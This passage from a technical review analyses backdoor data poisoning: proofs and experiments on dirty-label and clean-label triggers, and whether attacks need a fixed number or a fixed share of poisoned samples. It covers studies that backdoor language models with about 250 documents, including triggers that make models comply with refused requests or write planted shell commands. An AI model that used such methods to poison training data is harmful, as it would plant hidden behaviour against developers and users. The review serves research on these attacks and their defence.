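In this step, the published proof replaces sums of residuals with numbers of samples, which is valid only if clean and poisoned samples have residuals of similar size. If the poisons had much smaller residuals, the ratio could be larger, but B would then already be more than twice G, so this gap seems harmless. The argument depends on the flipped labels, so it does not apply to clean-label poisons.

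### Loss and gradients on CIFAR-10

Li and Liu ran their experiments on two ordinary networks. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs to distinguish aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, and a LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, for 80 epochs to distinguish the digits 0 and 5 in MNIST. They tested the patch of Gu and colleagues and a trigger in all four corners of the image.

With the patch on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first five epochs. The norm of the average gradient was also larger for poisoned images in those epochs, but this norm depends on how closely the individual gradients align as well as on their size. Both results fit the theory, but they match earlier measurements and would fit other theories too.

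In the last hidden layer, the representations of poisoned images were closer in direction to those of clean images from the target class than to those from their true class, but they did not cluster with the clean target-class images. The theory suggests something similar, because a poisoned image keeps the feature of its true class and adds a trigger that outweighs it.

### From poisoning rates to poison counts

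In the most informative experiment, Li and Liu varied the size of the training set from 2,000 to 10,000 images and the poisoning rate from 1% to 10%. They report that larger training sets needed lower poisoning rates. With the patch on MNIST, the lowest tested poisoning rate at which the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time was 4% for 4,000 images, 3% for 6,000, and 2% for 8,000 and 10,000. They take this as support for their condition on the number of poisoned samples.

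The results look different when each poisoning rate is multiplied by the size of the training set to give the number of poisoned samples. This conversion is this report's own and relies on the definition of the poisoning rate as m/n in the discussion of the theorem, which the appendix on the experiments does not change. The table shows attack success rates on MNIST in per cent, and a dash marks a combination that the experiment did not include.

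| Poisons | 2,000 images | 4,000 images | 6,000 images | 8,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | – | – | – |
| 60 | 0.8 | – | 0.3 | – | – |
| 80 | 0.8 | 1.0 | – | 7.0 | – |
| 100 | 0.8 | – | – | – | 79.2 |
| 120 | 1.1 | 85.8 | 84.3 | – | – |
| 160 | 3.0 | 96.3 | – | 98.9 | – |
| 180 | 11.3 | – | 95.5 | – | – |
| 200 | 69.0 | 99.2 | – | – | 99.3 |

For training sets of 4,000 images or more, attack success rises steeply between roughly 80 and 180 poisoned images, regardless of the set's size. Larger sets therefore need a smaller share of poisoned images.

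For a given trigger and K, Condition 6 requires a fixed share m/n, so the required number of poisons should grow with the training set, which is not what the table shows. If the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the table does not contradict it, but cannot confirm it either. The comparison between trigger and noise, mα³ against ν³, fits the table better because it does not involve n.

The smallest training set, with 2,000 images, is an exception, as even 200 poisons gave a success rate of only 69%. One possible reason is that all runs lasted 80 epochs, so at the same batch size the smallest set had half as many training steps as the set of 4,000 images. But the exception did not appear elsewhere. With the four-corner trigger on MNIST, 80 poisons among 2,000 images reached 84%. On CIFAR-10 with the patch, the smallest set was if anything the easiest to poison. There, 80 poisons gave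 99% success among 2,000 images, 94% among 4,000 and 84% among 8,000. The tables give one value per setting without error bars, so small differences mean little.

Li and Liu also recorded the epoch after which the success rate stayed above 95%. T_v is measured in gradient steps, and if the batch size is fixed, the number of steps in an epoch is proportional to n. The time in epochs should therefore be proportional to 1/m. With 10,000 MNIST images, increasing the number of poisons from 200 to 1,000 should then cut the time to a fifth, but it only halved it, from 18 epochs to 9.

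These runs do not show whether the network learned the trigger before the classes, because the tables give clean accuracy only for the end of training. Telling a 0 from a 5 is so easy that the LeNet-5 had probably learned it well before the ninth epoch. If so, the backdoor formed even though the network learned the classes first.

### The effect of trigger strength

In further runs with 6,000 images, Li and Liu mixed the trigger with the original patch. MNIST's background is black, so an equal mixture halves the trigger's brightness. The attack's success rate passed 50% between 60 and 120 poisoned samples with the full trigger, between 120 and 180 at three-quarters strength, and between 300 and 360 at half strength. At quarter strength, 600 poisoned samples had no effect.

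By this report's calculation, halving the strength thus multiplied the required number of poisons by between 2.5 and 6. A law in which mα² has to reach a fixed value predicts a factor of 4, and a law in mα³ predicts 8, so only the squared law fits. This is unsurprising, since real networks do not use a cubic activation.

On CIFAR-10, the strength mattered less than either law predicts. Reducing it to a quarter of its full value raised the required number of poisoned samples from between 60 and 120 to between 360 and 420, a factor of 3 to 7, whereas the squared law predicts a factor of 16.

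### What the assumptions leave out

No real data set comes close to meeting the dimension condition. Even with three patches per image and a single class feature, a training set of 10,000 images would need patches with far more than 8 billion dimensions, whereas an entire MNIST image has 784 pixels. The condition makes random noise vectors almost exactly perpendicular to each other and to the trigger, so that the three parts of the update do not interfere. Shen and colleagues need d to be much greater than n² for their theorem, but they believe it would be enough for d to be much greater than n.

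The network also has unusually few channels, only log d, which is about 23 for 8 billion dimensions. The proof needs several channels because the squared slope makes growth depend on the starting value of b. Poisons always push b upwards, but if b starts negative, the push weakens as b approaches zero, and b gets stuck there. With log d channels, at least one very probably starts with a positive response of the required size.

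The theorem assumes that the trigger is orthogonal to the class features, which excludes triggers that resemble one. Li and Liu allow some overlap in their informal argument. With unit-length class features and few poisons, the overlap v·μ_k multiplied by α has to stay below the smaller of n/(mα²) and mα⁴/n, which is 0.16 at a poisoning rate of 1% and α = 2. The theorem also requires the trigger to be at least about as strong as a class feature, so it doesn't cover faint triggers.

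Full-batch gradient descent uses every poisoned image at every step, but in practice training uses small batches. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a batch of 128 random images contains 1.3 poisoned images on average, and about 28% of batches contain none. The trigger's average effect on the gradient is the same, but the proof does not cover the fluctuations between batches. Shen and colleagues list full-batch training among the simplifications in their own theorem that do not seem essential.

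A more serious limit for anyone who wants numbers is that all conditions and times hold only up to unknown constants, and most also up to powers of log d. The theorem shows how the number of poisons needed changes with n, K and α, but it cannot be used to calculate that number for a given data set.

### A quadratic neuron with exact constants

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, drop several of these assumptions. Their results hold for any number of dimensions and any angle between the trigger and the class feature, and they give exact formulas for clean accuracy and attack success. The model is a single neuron that adds a squared term to a linear classifier:

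$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\frac{\beta}{2}\,(u\cdot x)^2+c .$$

The inputs come from two normally distributed classes, and the attacker uses dirty-label poisons. Without the squared term, the model is a linear classifier and follows the inverse-square-root law.

With the squared term, the neuron can respond to α² instead of α. The attack then depends on the poisoning rate times α⁴, so the required trigger strength grows only as one over the fourth root of the rate. With a hundredth as many poisoned samples, the trigger has to be about 3.2 times as strong, compared with ten times in the linear case. In both cases, clean accuracy does not change to first order in the poisoning rate. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other data sets, networks in the feature-learning regime needed a weaker trigger than lazy ones at every poisoning rate.

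Seddik and Seddik give up following training in order to get an exact result. They fix the direction u where it responds most strongly to the trigger relative to the noise, then solve for the weights that minimise the squared loss on unlimited data. In their tests, gradient descent on all the parameters found a direction with 60% to 95% of the maximum response, so the choice is reasonable but optimistic. With unlimited data, the network cannot memorise individual samples, and poisoning can be measured only as a share of the data, not as a number of samples.

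Flynn and colleagues likewise leave non-convex feature maps to future work.

The predicted exponents also differ from each other and from the measurements. Halving the strength means the number of poisons must rise fourfold according to condition 6, eightfold according to the cubic race, and sixteenfold according to the quadratic neuron. In Li and Liu's MNIST runs, the number of poisons rose at most sixfold.

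## Whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters, 2025 to 2026

How practical it is to poison a language model depends on whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned samples or a fixed share of the training data. A model with 13 billion parameters (weights) might train on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an attack needed 0.1% of that text, the attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, by this report's calculation. If it needed a fixed number instead, the same few hundred documents would work on small and large models alike.

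### Gibberish from 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a collection of text. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest models with half and with double the number of tokens per parameter.

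The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger string. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. Souly and colleagues trained three models for every combination of settings, 72 in total. They measured the backdoor's success by comparing the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when a text is improbable. At an increase of 50, the text was already visibly degraded.

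With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

These thresholds alone are a coarse test, because requirements of 110 and 240 documents would have produced the same result in the experiment. By this report's calculation, the thresholds rule out a requirement that grows with the square root of the training set's size, since it would have risen by a factor of 4.7. Growth with the fourth root remains possible, since the requirement would have risen only by a factor of 2.2.

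The timing of the backdoor's appearance is better evidence. Halfway through training, every model had been trained on half of its poisoned documents, but the amount of clean text differed more than twentyfold between models. The backdoor still appeared at a similar stage of training in all of them, and with 500 poisoned documents the models' results overlapped throughout training.

In these runs the larger models also had more data, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. Souly and colleagues therefore varied the data while keeping the model fixed. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

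Another test started from three points in Pythia's original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. With the same learning rate (the step size of training), about four batches of pure poison produced a high success rate each time, regardless of how much clean text the model had already seen.

### Fine-tuning and the limits of the constant count

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to make a pretrained model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo so that a trigger made them comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Again, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned samples than on the number of clean ones, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, the success rate passed 80% with between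 50 and 90 poisoned samples at all three training set sizes.

"Near-constant" is the more accurate word for these results. Souly and colleagues used a program that searches for simple equations to describe the success rates. For Llama it found

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{m}}.$$

According to this equation, a success rate of 80% requires about 30 poisoned samples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000, so the required number grows like log log n, where n is the size of the training set. For Pythia, the search found no dependence on n. The paper cautions that other equations fit about as well within the tested range, so this one is weak evidence about much larger training sets.

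How the poisoned samples are distributed across batches also matters. When Pythia's batches contained a higher proportion of poisoned samples, the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. The test with pure batches fits this explanation, since four batches of 1,024 samples contain about 4,100 poisoned samples but provide only four steps.

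In fine-tuning, spreading the poisoned samples evenly through training worked best. In one comparison, 20 poisoned samples were enough at the beginning of training but not at the end, although other runs with poison at the beginning mostly failed. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but guess that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a place from which the backdoor is harder to learn. If the order of the samples changes the result, the number of poisoned samples alone cannot determine it.

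The planted behaviours (gibberish, a change of language and compliance with a request) were also simple to describe and measure. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. They do not show that the backdoors survive the rest of a developer's training. When they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero.

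Later work has studied more complex behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors in models that write shell commands, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and followed them from pretraining through three kinds of later training. After that later training, the models never produced the planted output in response to ordinary requests for commands. This result shows how well such a backdoor stays hidden, but not how many poisoned documents are needed to plant it.

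*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), by contrast, measures the poison as a share of the tokens, and finds in four sizes of language model that sensitivity to poisoning depends on model size and on how far training has progressed. But its scaling curves use clean validation text, so they show how much the poison harms ordinary predictions. The two results are compatible, because a fixed number of documents could plant a working trigger in a large model while doing less and less harm to its ordinary predictions.

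*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of fine-tuned models, reports that backdoor attacks using small numbers of poisoned samples regularly succeeded in earlier work on both pretraining and fine-tuning.

### When one sample is enough

Wang and colleagues left open when an attack can succeed as the poisoning rate goes to zero. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) give one answer in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, which studies attacks that use a single poisoned sample. Earlier proofs for such attacks assumed that the attacker knows all the training data. Here the attacker knows only some general facts, such as the number of samples n, the length R of the longest clean input, and the range of the model's outputs, from −B to B.

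Their poison is not an ordinary image with a trigger on it. It is a single vector x_p of length r in a random direction, labelled as the target class. At test time the attacker adds B·x_p to an input. The learner fits a linear classifier with weights w by minimising

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\;1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i).$$

This is the hinge loss, which is zero once a sample's output favours its label by at least 1. The constant C sets how much this loss counts relative to the penalty on large weights.

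The proof uses the condition that the gradient vanishes at the minimum. The weights are then C times a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and by a number between 0 and 1. That number is 1 for any sample with an output still short of 1. Suppose the poison is such a sample. Its own contribution to its output is Cr². A random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given input, so with high probability the cosine of the angle between the poison and every clean input is less than some small τ. The n clean inputs can then lower the poison's output by at most CnτRr in total, and

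$$w\cdot x_p \;\ge\; C\,(r^2-n\tau R\,r).$$

If the right-hand side is above 1, the poison's output cannot be short of 1 after all. That happens when

$$r \;>\; \tfrac12\Big(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+4/C}\Big).$$

The output on a triggered input is w·x + B(w·x_p). The clean term, w·x, is at least −B and the trigger term adds at least B, so the classifier always predicts the target class.

The sufficient length therefore grows at least in proportion to n, so the attacker needs only one poisoned sample but may need to make it very long. Spambase, one of the data sets Peinemann and colleagues use, has about 2,000 training emails, each described by 57 numbers. By this report's calculation, the bound for a failure probability of 5% is roughly 1,000 times the length of the longest clean input. A developer could find such a sample by sorting the data by length. Peinemann and colleagues say they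 do not study whether a defender could detect the attack.

In their experiments, much shorter samples than the bound requires worked. On Spambase, neither the poison nor the trigger was longer than the longest clean input. The bound is larger probably because it assumes that all clean samples counteract the poison as strongly as possible, whereas in real data most of these effects cancel out. Across the classification data sets, the poisoned models assigned every triggered test input to the target class and lost at most a modest amount of accuracy on clean inputs.

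If the poison points in a direction that no clean input uses, the overlap is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, which does not depend on n. The attack cannot fail, and the classifier treats clean inputs exactly as it would without the poison. This is also the case in which Manoj's theory allows a backdoor.

This report's own calculation shows that whether the required length depends on n is determined by how the learner sets the penalty. Dividing the loss by Cn turns it into an average loss with a penalty of strength λ = 1/(Cn). If the learner holds C fixed, the required length stays constant, but the penalty weakens relative to the average loss as the training set grows. If the learner holds λ fixed instead, the required length is √(λn), which grows with n and is the inverse-square-root law of the linear models for a poisoning rate of 1/n.

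Peinemann and colleagues extend the result to deep ReLU networks without bias terms. They assume very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values, and they use the tangent kernel to track the network's output during training. A random direction remains fairly distinct from the clean inputs as it passes through these layers, so a poison vector of sufficient length eventually gets a positive output. The sufficient length again depends on n.

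The last step uses the fact that doubling the input of such a network doubles its output. Adding a very long trigger α·x_p to an input x therefore gives α times the output for x_p + x/α, which is almost the poison itself. The network hardly has to generalize the trigger to new images, because the trigger is so much larger than they are. In a CIFAR-10 task of separating vehicles from animals, the poison was no longer than the longest clean image, but the trigger was about four times as long. Peinemann and colleagues note that these results are most relevant to the lazy regime.

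### A neuron that learns to detect the trigger

Seddik and Seddik's quadratic neuron, described in the previous section, is a linear classifier with an added term, (β/2)(u·x)², that lets it learn a feature for the trigger. The two classes are equally common, and a share π of the non-target class carries the trigger αv and the wrong label, so the poisoning rate as this report defines it is π/2.

The natural unit of trigger strength in this model is

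$$A=\alpha T,\qquad T=\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v},$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise within each class. If v is a principal direction of the noise with standard deviation s, then T = 1/s, and A is the number of standard deviations by which the trigger moves an input. This is the whitened trigger strength.

Without poison, the best value of β is zero. With a small share of poison and a trigger unrelated to the class signal, the size of β becomes

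$$|\beta|\approx \pi\,\frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)}\,A^2 .$$

S is the strength of the class signal, measured as the distance from a class mean to the decision boundary in standard deviations. Training on the poisoned samples therefore activates a detector that would have stayed inactive with clean data alone.

The detector works because squaring enlarges the difference between clean and triggered inputs. On clean inputs u·x has mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages 1. On triggered inputs the square averages A² + 1. The gap between the two groups is therefore A² in the squared feature, compared with A for a linear classifier. On a triggered input the detector contributes (|β|/2)A² to the output, which grows like πA⁴, whereas the linear part's contribution grows like πA².

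When π is small, the attack success rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\,q\right),\qquad q=\frac{\pi A^2}{2+\pi A^2}\ \text{ or }\ q=\frac{\pi A^4}{4+\pi A^4},$$

without and with the learned feature respectively. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Keeping the success rate the same means keeping πA² or πA⁴ the same, which gives the two scaling laws already described, with π to the power −1/2 or −1/4.

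With S = 1.5, clean accuracy is Φ(1.5), or about 93%. A success rate of 90% requires the argument of Φ to be 1.28. The trigger must therefore add 2.78 to the starting value of −1.5, out of a maximum of 5.5/1.5 = 3.67, so q must be 0.759. This requires πA² = 6.29 in the linear model and πA⁴ = 12.6 with the learned feature. At π = 1%, the whitened strength A is √629 ≈ 25 in the linear model and the fourth root of 1,257, about 6, with the learned feature. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

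| Poisoned share π of the source class | Strength without the learned feature | Strength with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |
| 0.0001% | 2,507 | 60 |

Learning the feature does not raise the highest success rate an attacker can reach with a very strong trigger. That rate is about 98.5% in both cases here, because the noise along the class signal keeps a few triggered inputs from being misclassified.

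To test the formulas, Seddik and Seddik estimated the class means and the covariance of pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. They then drew 10,000 artificial samples with the same statistics and used these instead of real images for the quadratic neuron. For π between 1% and 36%, the required strength closely followed the two predicted powers.

On purely synthetic data with π = 1% and α = 5, the success rate was 70% with the learned feature and 33% without it, and clean accuracy was 93% in both cases. With the MNIST statistics and α = 1, the success rates were 97% and 15%, but clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85%, although the theory predicts equal accuracies. Something besides the trigger detector must therefore differ between the two MNIST models, so the synthetic result is the fairer measure of the detector's effect.

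The paper's description of T conflicts with its formula. It describes T as large when the trigger points along directions in which the data already vary, and concludes that such triggers make the attack easier. But T = 1/s along a principal direction, so T is large where the variance is small. The formula is therefore consistent with the findings of Wang and colleagues and of Flynn and colleagues that low-variance directions are best for the attacker. The experiments placed the trigger along the direction of highest variance, which by the formula makes the attack hardest.

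### Whether the learned feature explains the constant count

Seddik and Seddik's formula contains only the share π and the strength A. At a fixed strength it requires a fixed share, so the number of poisoned samples has to grow in proportion to the training set. Seddik and Seddik nevertheless call their result the theoretical counterpart of the constant number of documents in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The formula does greatly lower the requirements for rare poisons, as the last row of the table shows.

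The following calculation of the mismatch is again this report's own. Suppose a trigger reaches 90% success on the smallest standard training set, which has 12 billion tokens. The largest has 260 billion, so the same number of poisoned samples makes up a share 21.7 times smaller. With S = 1.5, q falls from 0.759 to 0.127 and the success rate falls from 90% to 15%, compared with 7% without any poison. The drop is identical in the linear model, because the learned feature changes only how share trades off against strength, and strength is constant here.

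A larger model might make up for the smaller share of poisoned samples by responding more strongly to the same trigger string, but this does not explain the fine-tuning experiments. With the learned feature, the response would have to be only 2.2 times as strong, compared with 4.7 times in the linear model. In the fine-tuning experiments, however, the clean data grew a hundredfold while the model and trigger stayed the same, and the formula would require a trigger 3.2 times as strong.

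The mismatch arises because the weights minimise an average loss on unlimited data, where only the share of each kind of sample matters. No activation function would change that. For the number of poisoned samples to matter, a theory has to account for how long training lasts.

### One pass over the data

The argument that follows is this report's own and has not been proved for real networks. It returns to the linear model of the first section, where the final weight on the trigger is proportional to the sum of the poisoned samples' residuals over all steps. Suppose training goes through n samples once, in random batches of size k. Each poisoned sample then pushes the trigger weight only once, in proportion to its residual r_i at that moment, so

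$$\text{final trigger weight}=\frac{\eta\,\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i .$$

The sum has m terms, and n does not appear. More clean data make each poison a smaller share of the whole, but they also lengthen training by the same factor, and the two effects cancel. Other rules for how long to train give other answers:

| Length of training | Number of pushes on the trigger weight | What matters |
|---|---|---|
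| One pass | m | Number |
| E passes | E·m | Number |
| A fixed number K of batches | K·k·m/n on average | Share |
| Until the penalised average loss is at its minimum | No fixed number | Share |

The language-model experiments belong in the first row. Li and Liu's MNIST runs belong in the second, since every training set got 80 passes. In those runs too, the number of poisoned samples fitted the results better than their share. The formulas for linear classifiers and the quadratic neuron belong in the last row. On this account, the theories and the language-model experiments disagree because they concern different rules for when training stops.

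The residuals still have to stay large until the backdoor forms. This is plausible for the gibberish attack, because nothing in ordinary text helps a model predict random tokens. The clean data keep the residual high for dirty-label poisons, as in the two-weight example.

The clean data also raise the bar, however, because a model that has learned the class more firmly needs more weight on the trigger to overrule it. The same example shows by how much. With batches of one sample and evenly spread dirty-label poisons, an approximate solution of its equations says that the trigger overtakes the class signal when

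$$\eta\,m\approx\log\frac{n}{m}+2 .$$

With a step size of η = 0.1, this takes about 50 poisons among 1,000 samples and about 90 among 100,000. The step size is arbitrary, so only the ratio of the two counts is meaningful. A hundredfold increase in data raises the required number by a factor of 1.8. This is close to constant, but still a larger increase than the one from 30 to 34 in the equation for Llama.

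### What could upset the argument

Poisoned samples change the model's weights equally only if the learning rate stays constant. Most training runs lower it towards the end, so late poisoned samples have less effect. Souly and colleagues found in fine-tuning that a falling learning rate made little difference when poisoned samples were spread evenly through training, but made those at the end much less effective.

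They also found that reducing the overall learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned samples needed for an 80% success rate from 20 to 90. A rise is expected, because each poisoned sample changes the model less at a lower learning rate. But if the total push were all that mattered, the number should have risen 16 times rather than 4.5 times. Perhaps a high learning rate also makes the clean samples erase more of the backdoor between one poisoned sample and the next.

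Such forgetting is the most serious threat to the argument, since a larger training set puts more clean steps between poisoned samples. Suppose each clean step shrinks the trigger weight by a small fixed fraction. In a long enough run, the weight settles at the level where each poisoned sample adds as much as the clean steps before the next one remove. That level depends on the share of poisoned samples. A constant number can therefore suffice only if forgetting is slow compared with the length of training. In Pythia, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, which is much slower than a fixed fraction per step. But in Llama, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean samples almost completely removed a backdoor planted at the start.

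Language models usually train with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If poisons are rare, that average comes almost entirely from clean samples, and how far one poison moves the weights still does not depend on n. But many poisons in the same batch raise the average themselves, so a hundred of them move the weights less than a hundred times as far as one. This would explain why poisons were less efficient in Pythia when they were densely packed, an effect that the formula for plain gradient descent does not predict.

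The argument does not account for model size. Developers usually train larger models with larger batches and lower learning rates, both of which reduce the push from a single sample. But larger models also tend to learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues point out. Within the range they tested, up to 13 billion parameters, these effects seem to have roughly cancelled out, but no theory described here explains why, or whether they would still do so in a model many times larger.

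## Why the proofs do not extend to clean-label poisons and deep networks

Li and Liu's theorem describes backdoor learning through the whole of training, but only for dirty-label poisons in a two-layer network. One way they distinguish spurious features from triggers is that samples with a spurious feature keep their correct label. By that criterion, a clean-label trigger is a rare spurious feature, and their proof does not cover it. The bounds of Yu and colleagues cover clean labels but do not describe how the network changes during training.

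### The convolutional-network proof with correct labels

The attempt below to carry the proof over is this report's own. It keeps the network, the image patches and the conditions of Li and Liu. The attacker now puts the trigger αv into m images of the target class and leaves their labels alone, so the class feature and the trigger both favour the label. If we neglect noise, one step changes the responses by

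$$\Delta g_k=\frac{\eta}{n}\,\phi'(g_k)\Big(\sum_{\text{clean, }\mu_k} r_i+\sum_{\text{poisoned, }\mu_k} r_i\Big),\qquad \Delta b=\frac{\eta}{n}\,\alpha^2\,\phi'(b)\sum_{\text{poisoned}} r_i .$$

The clean-label case differs from the dirty-label case by only one sign, which makes the poisons strengthen the class features instead of weakening them. Early in training every residual is about 1/2, so the network's response to the trigger grows exactly as before, and it still learns the trigger before the class features if α³ is well above n/(mK). At that point the network hardly responds to the class features, so adding the trigger to images of the other class moves them to the target class, and the attack succeeds even though the poisons are correctly labeled.

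Let B again be the total output from the trigger and G the total output from a class feature. The late-stage lemma of Li and Liu, however, depends on the poisons slowing the growth of G, which they do when their labels are flipped. With correct labels, every sample increases G. Only the poisons increase B, and their residual r(G + B) is smaller than the clean samples' r(G).

How fast the trigger falls behind depends on the ratio Q = mKα²/n, which condition 6 of the theorem requires to be large. Once the network has learned both patterns, the activation is linear, and dividing one growth rate by the other gives

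$$\frac{dB}{dG}=Q\,\frac{r(G+B)}{r(G)}\approx Q\,e^{-B}.$$

B then grows only like the logarithm of G, so G eventually overtakes it and the attack fails.

The same equations give rough times for when the attack starts and stops working. Let T be the time the network takes to learn the class features, 2K/σ₀ in the earlier table. The trigger emerges at about T/(Qα). From then until T, the network fits the poisons through the trigger alone, and B climbs to about log(2Q/σ₀). After T, G takes about Q·T longer to reach the same value. With 100 poisons among 10,000 images, 100 class features and α = 3, Q is 9, so the attack would start to work at about 4% of T and stop at about ten times T.

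This gives a testable prediction. If the trigger is strong enough for the network to learn it before the class features, the attack success rate should rise early, stay high while the network learns the classes, and then fall with no change in clean accuracy. If the network learns the class features first, fitting them uses up the poisons' residuals and the attack never starts. This second case resembles the two-weight example, in which clean-label poisons failed throughout.

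The fall could be hard to see because it comes when the loss on clean samples has dropped to the level that the loss on poisoned samples had at time T. In the illustration, with σ₀ = 0.01, that level is about 0.0006, and many training runs stop before they reach it. A step size that shrinks during training would delay the fall further, and a penalty on large weights could keep the outputs from growing that far.

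### Measurements of attack success during training

Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, recorded attack success throughout training on CIFAR-10. Their poisons were 500 target-class images with a trigger in all four corners, and most also had adversarial perturbations like those of Turner and colleagues. In ordinary training, the success rate of the perturbed poisons rose gradually from early on and jumped whenever the learning rate dropped, and they describe no later fall.

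Their curve does not test the prediction, because a perturbed image contains features of other classes. The features of its own class then do not fit it, and in the two-class example the largest-margin solution keeps the attack working indefinitely. Unperturbed poisons would be the right test. Attacks using them had an average success rate of 32.9% over five target classes, compared with 82.6% with moderate perturbations, but these rates were measured only after training, so they do not show how success changed during it.

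In the equations above, lowering the learning rate only slows training, so it cannot cause the jumps. Something the equations leave out must cause them, most likely the random variation between small batches, which a lower learning rate reduces.

Connor and Emanuele focused mainly on semi-supervised learning, where the network gets labels for a few images (250 here) and uses its own confident predictions to label the rest. The poisons were among the unlabelled images. The success rate stayed low for many steps, then rose sharply and remained high. Feedback is a simpler explanation for this than a response that obeys g′ = c·g², which would have the same shape. Once the network responds to the trigger, it labels more of the poisons as the target class, and those labels strengthen the response.

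Very strong perturbations helped attacks in ordinary training but made the semi-supervised attack fail. The network had assigned the poisons to many different classes, so the trigger no longer predicted any one of them. This matches how slowly networks learn attacks with several target classes.

*MetaPoison* (2020) followed networks for 200 epochs, although they had fitted the training set by around epoch 50. It used optimised clean-label poisons without a trigger. With 5% of the data poisoned, the loss that measures the attacker's failure fell until the attack almost always worked, then levelled off. With 0.5% poisoned, it hovered around the point where success and failure are equally likely. These attacks did not fade, but their poisons were designed to stay hard to fit, so the argument that attacks fade does not apply to them.

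### Feature collision

Optimised clean-label poisons avoid the weakness of plain ones. The attacker uses a trained network to choose changes to the pixels of a correctly labelled image, and keeps them small enough that a person would still agree with the label.

In Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision attack, the attacker gives the poison nearly the same features in the network's last hidden layer as a chosen test image, the target. Training on the poison with its correct label should then make the network assign the target to the poison's class.

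When the features are fixed, linear theory explains why this works. In the formula of Hayase and Oh, the effect of one poison is its similarity to the test input multiplied by the clean model's residual on the poison. Feature collision makes the similarity close to 1. It also makes the residual as large as for a dirty-label poison, because a clean model misclassifies the poison, as the attacker intends. One poison is then enough to change the predicted label of the target image. The application of the formula to feature collision is this report's own.

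Shafahi and colleagues tested the method with fixed features and then with trainable ones. They first retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained network to tell dogs from fish, using 1,801 images, one of which was a poison. They repeated this for 1,099 target images, and the attack worked every time. The last layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could always fit the poison. Fitting it rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first epoch.

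When Shafahi and colleagues trained every layer of a small network on CIFAR-10, a single poison failed. The decision boundary hardly moved, but the early layers changed so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target image's features stayed where they were. Training had repaired the flaw in the features that the attack relied on. The researchers then used 50 poisons, each made from a different image with a faint copy of the target image blended in. This attack succeeded about 60% of the time on one pair of classes. The boundary still did not move, but the target image's features now moved along with those of the poisons.

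The same perturbation had different effects in the lazy and feature-learning settings. A theorem that assumes fixed features would have predicted that a single poison would succeed in both.

### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) uses gradients in place of features. The attacker cannot add the target image to the training set with the wrong label, but can perturb correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient of the mislabelled target. Training on these images then pushes the network towards misclassifying the target. In one ImageNet experiment, altering 0.1% of the training images by less than 8 brightness units per pixel compromised a ResNet-34.

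Souri, Fowl and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agent*, extended the method in 2022 to backdoors that work on many images. The trigger is a small colourful patch that appears only at test time, never in the training data. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, they measured how often patched images of one source class received the target label:

| Poisons among 50,000 images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 25% |
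| 100 | 50% |
| 250 | 72% |
| 400 | 81% |
| 500 | 85% |

The attacked network had the same architecture as the attacker's but different starting weights.

These poisons do not fit the form x_i + αv. Each image has its own perturbation δ_i, and no fixed direction v is common to them all. What they share is their effect on the weights of a trained network. The attacker therefore faces two nested problems:

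$$\min_{\delta}\; L_{\text{attack}}\big(\theta(\delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\ \text{minimises}\ L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\delta).$$

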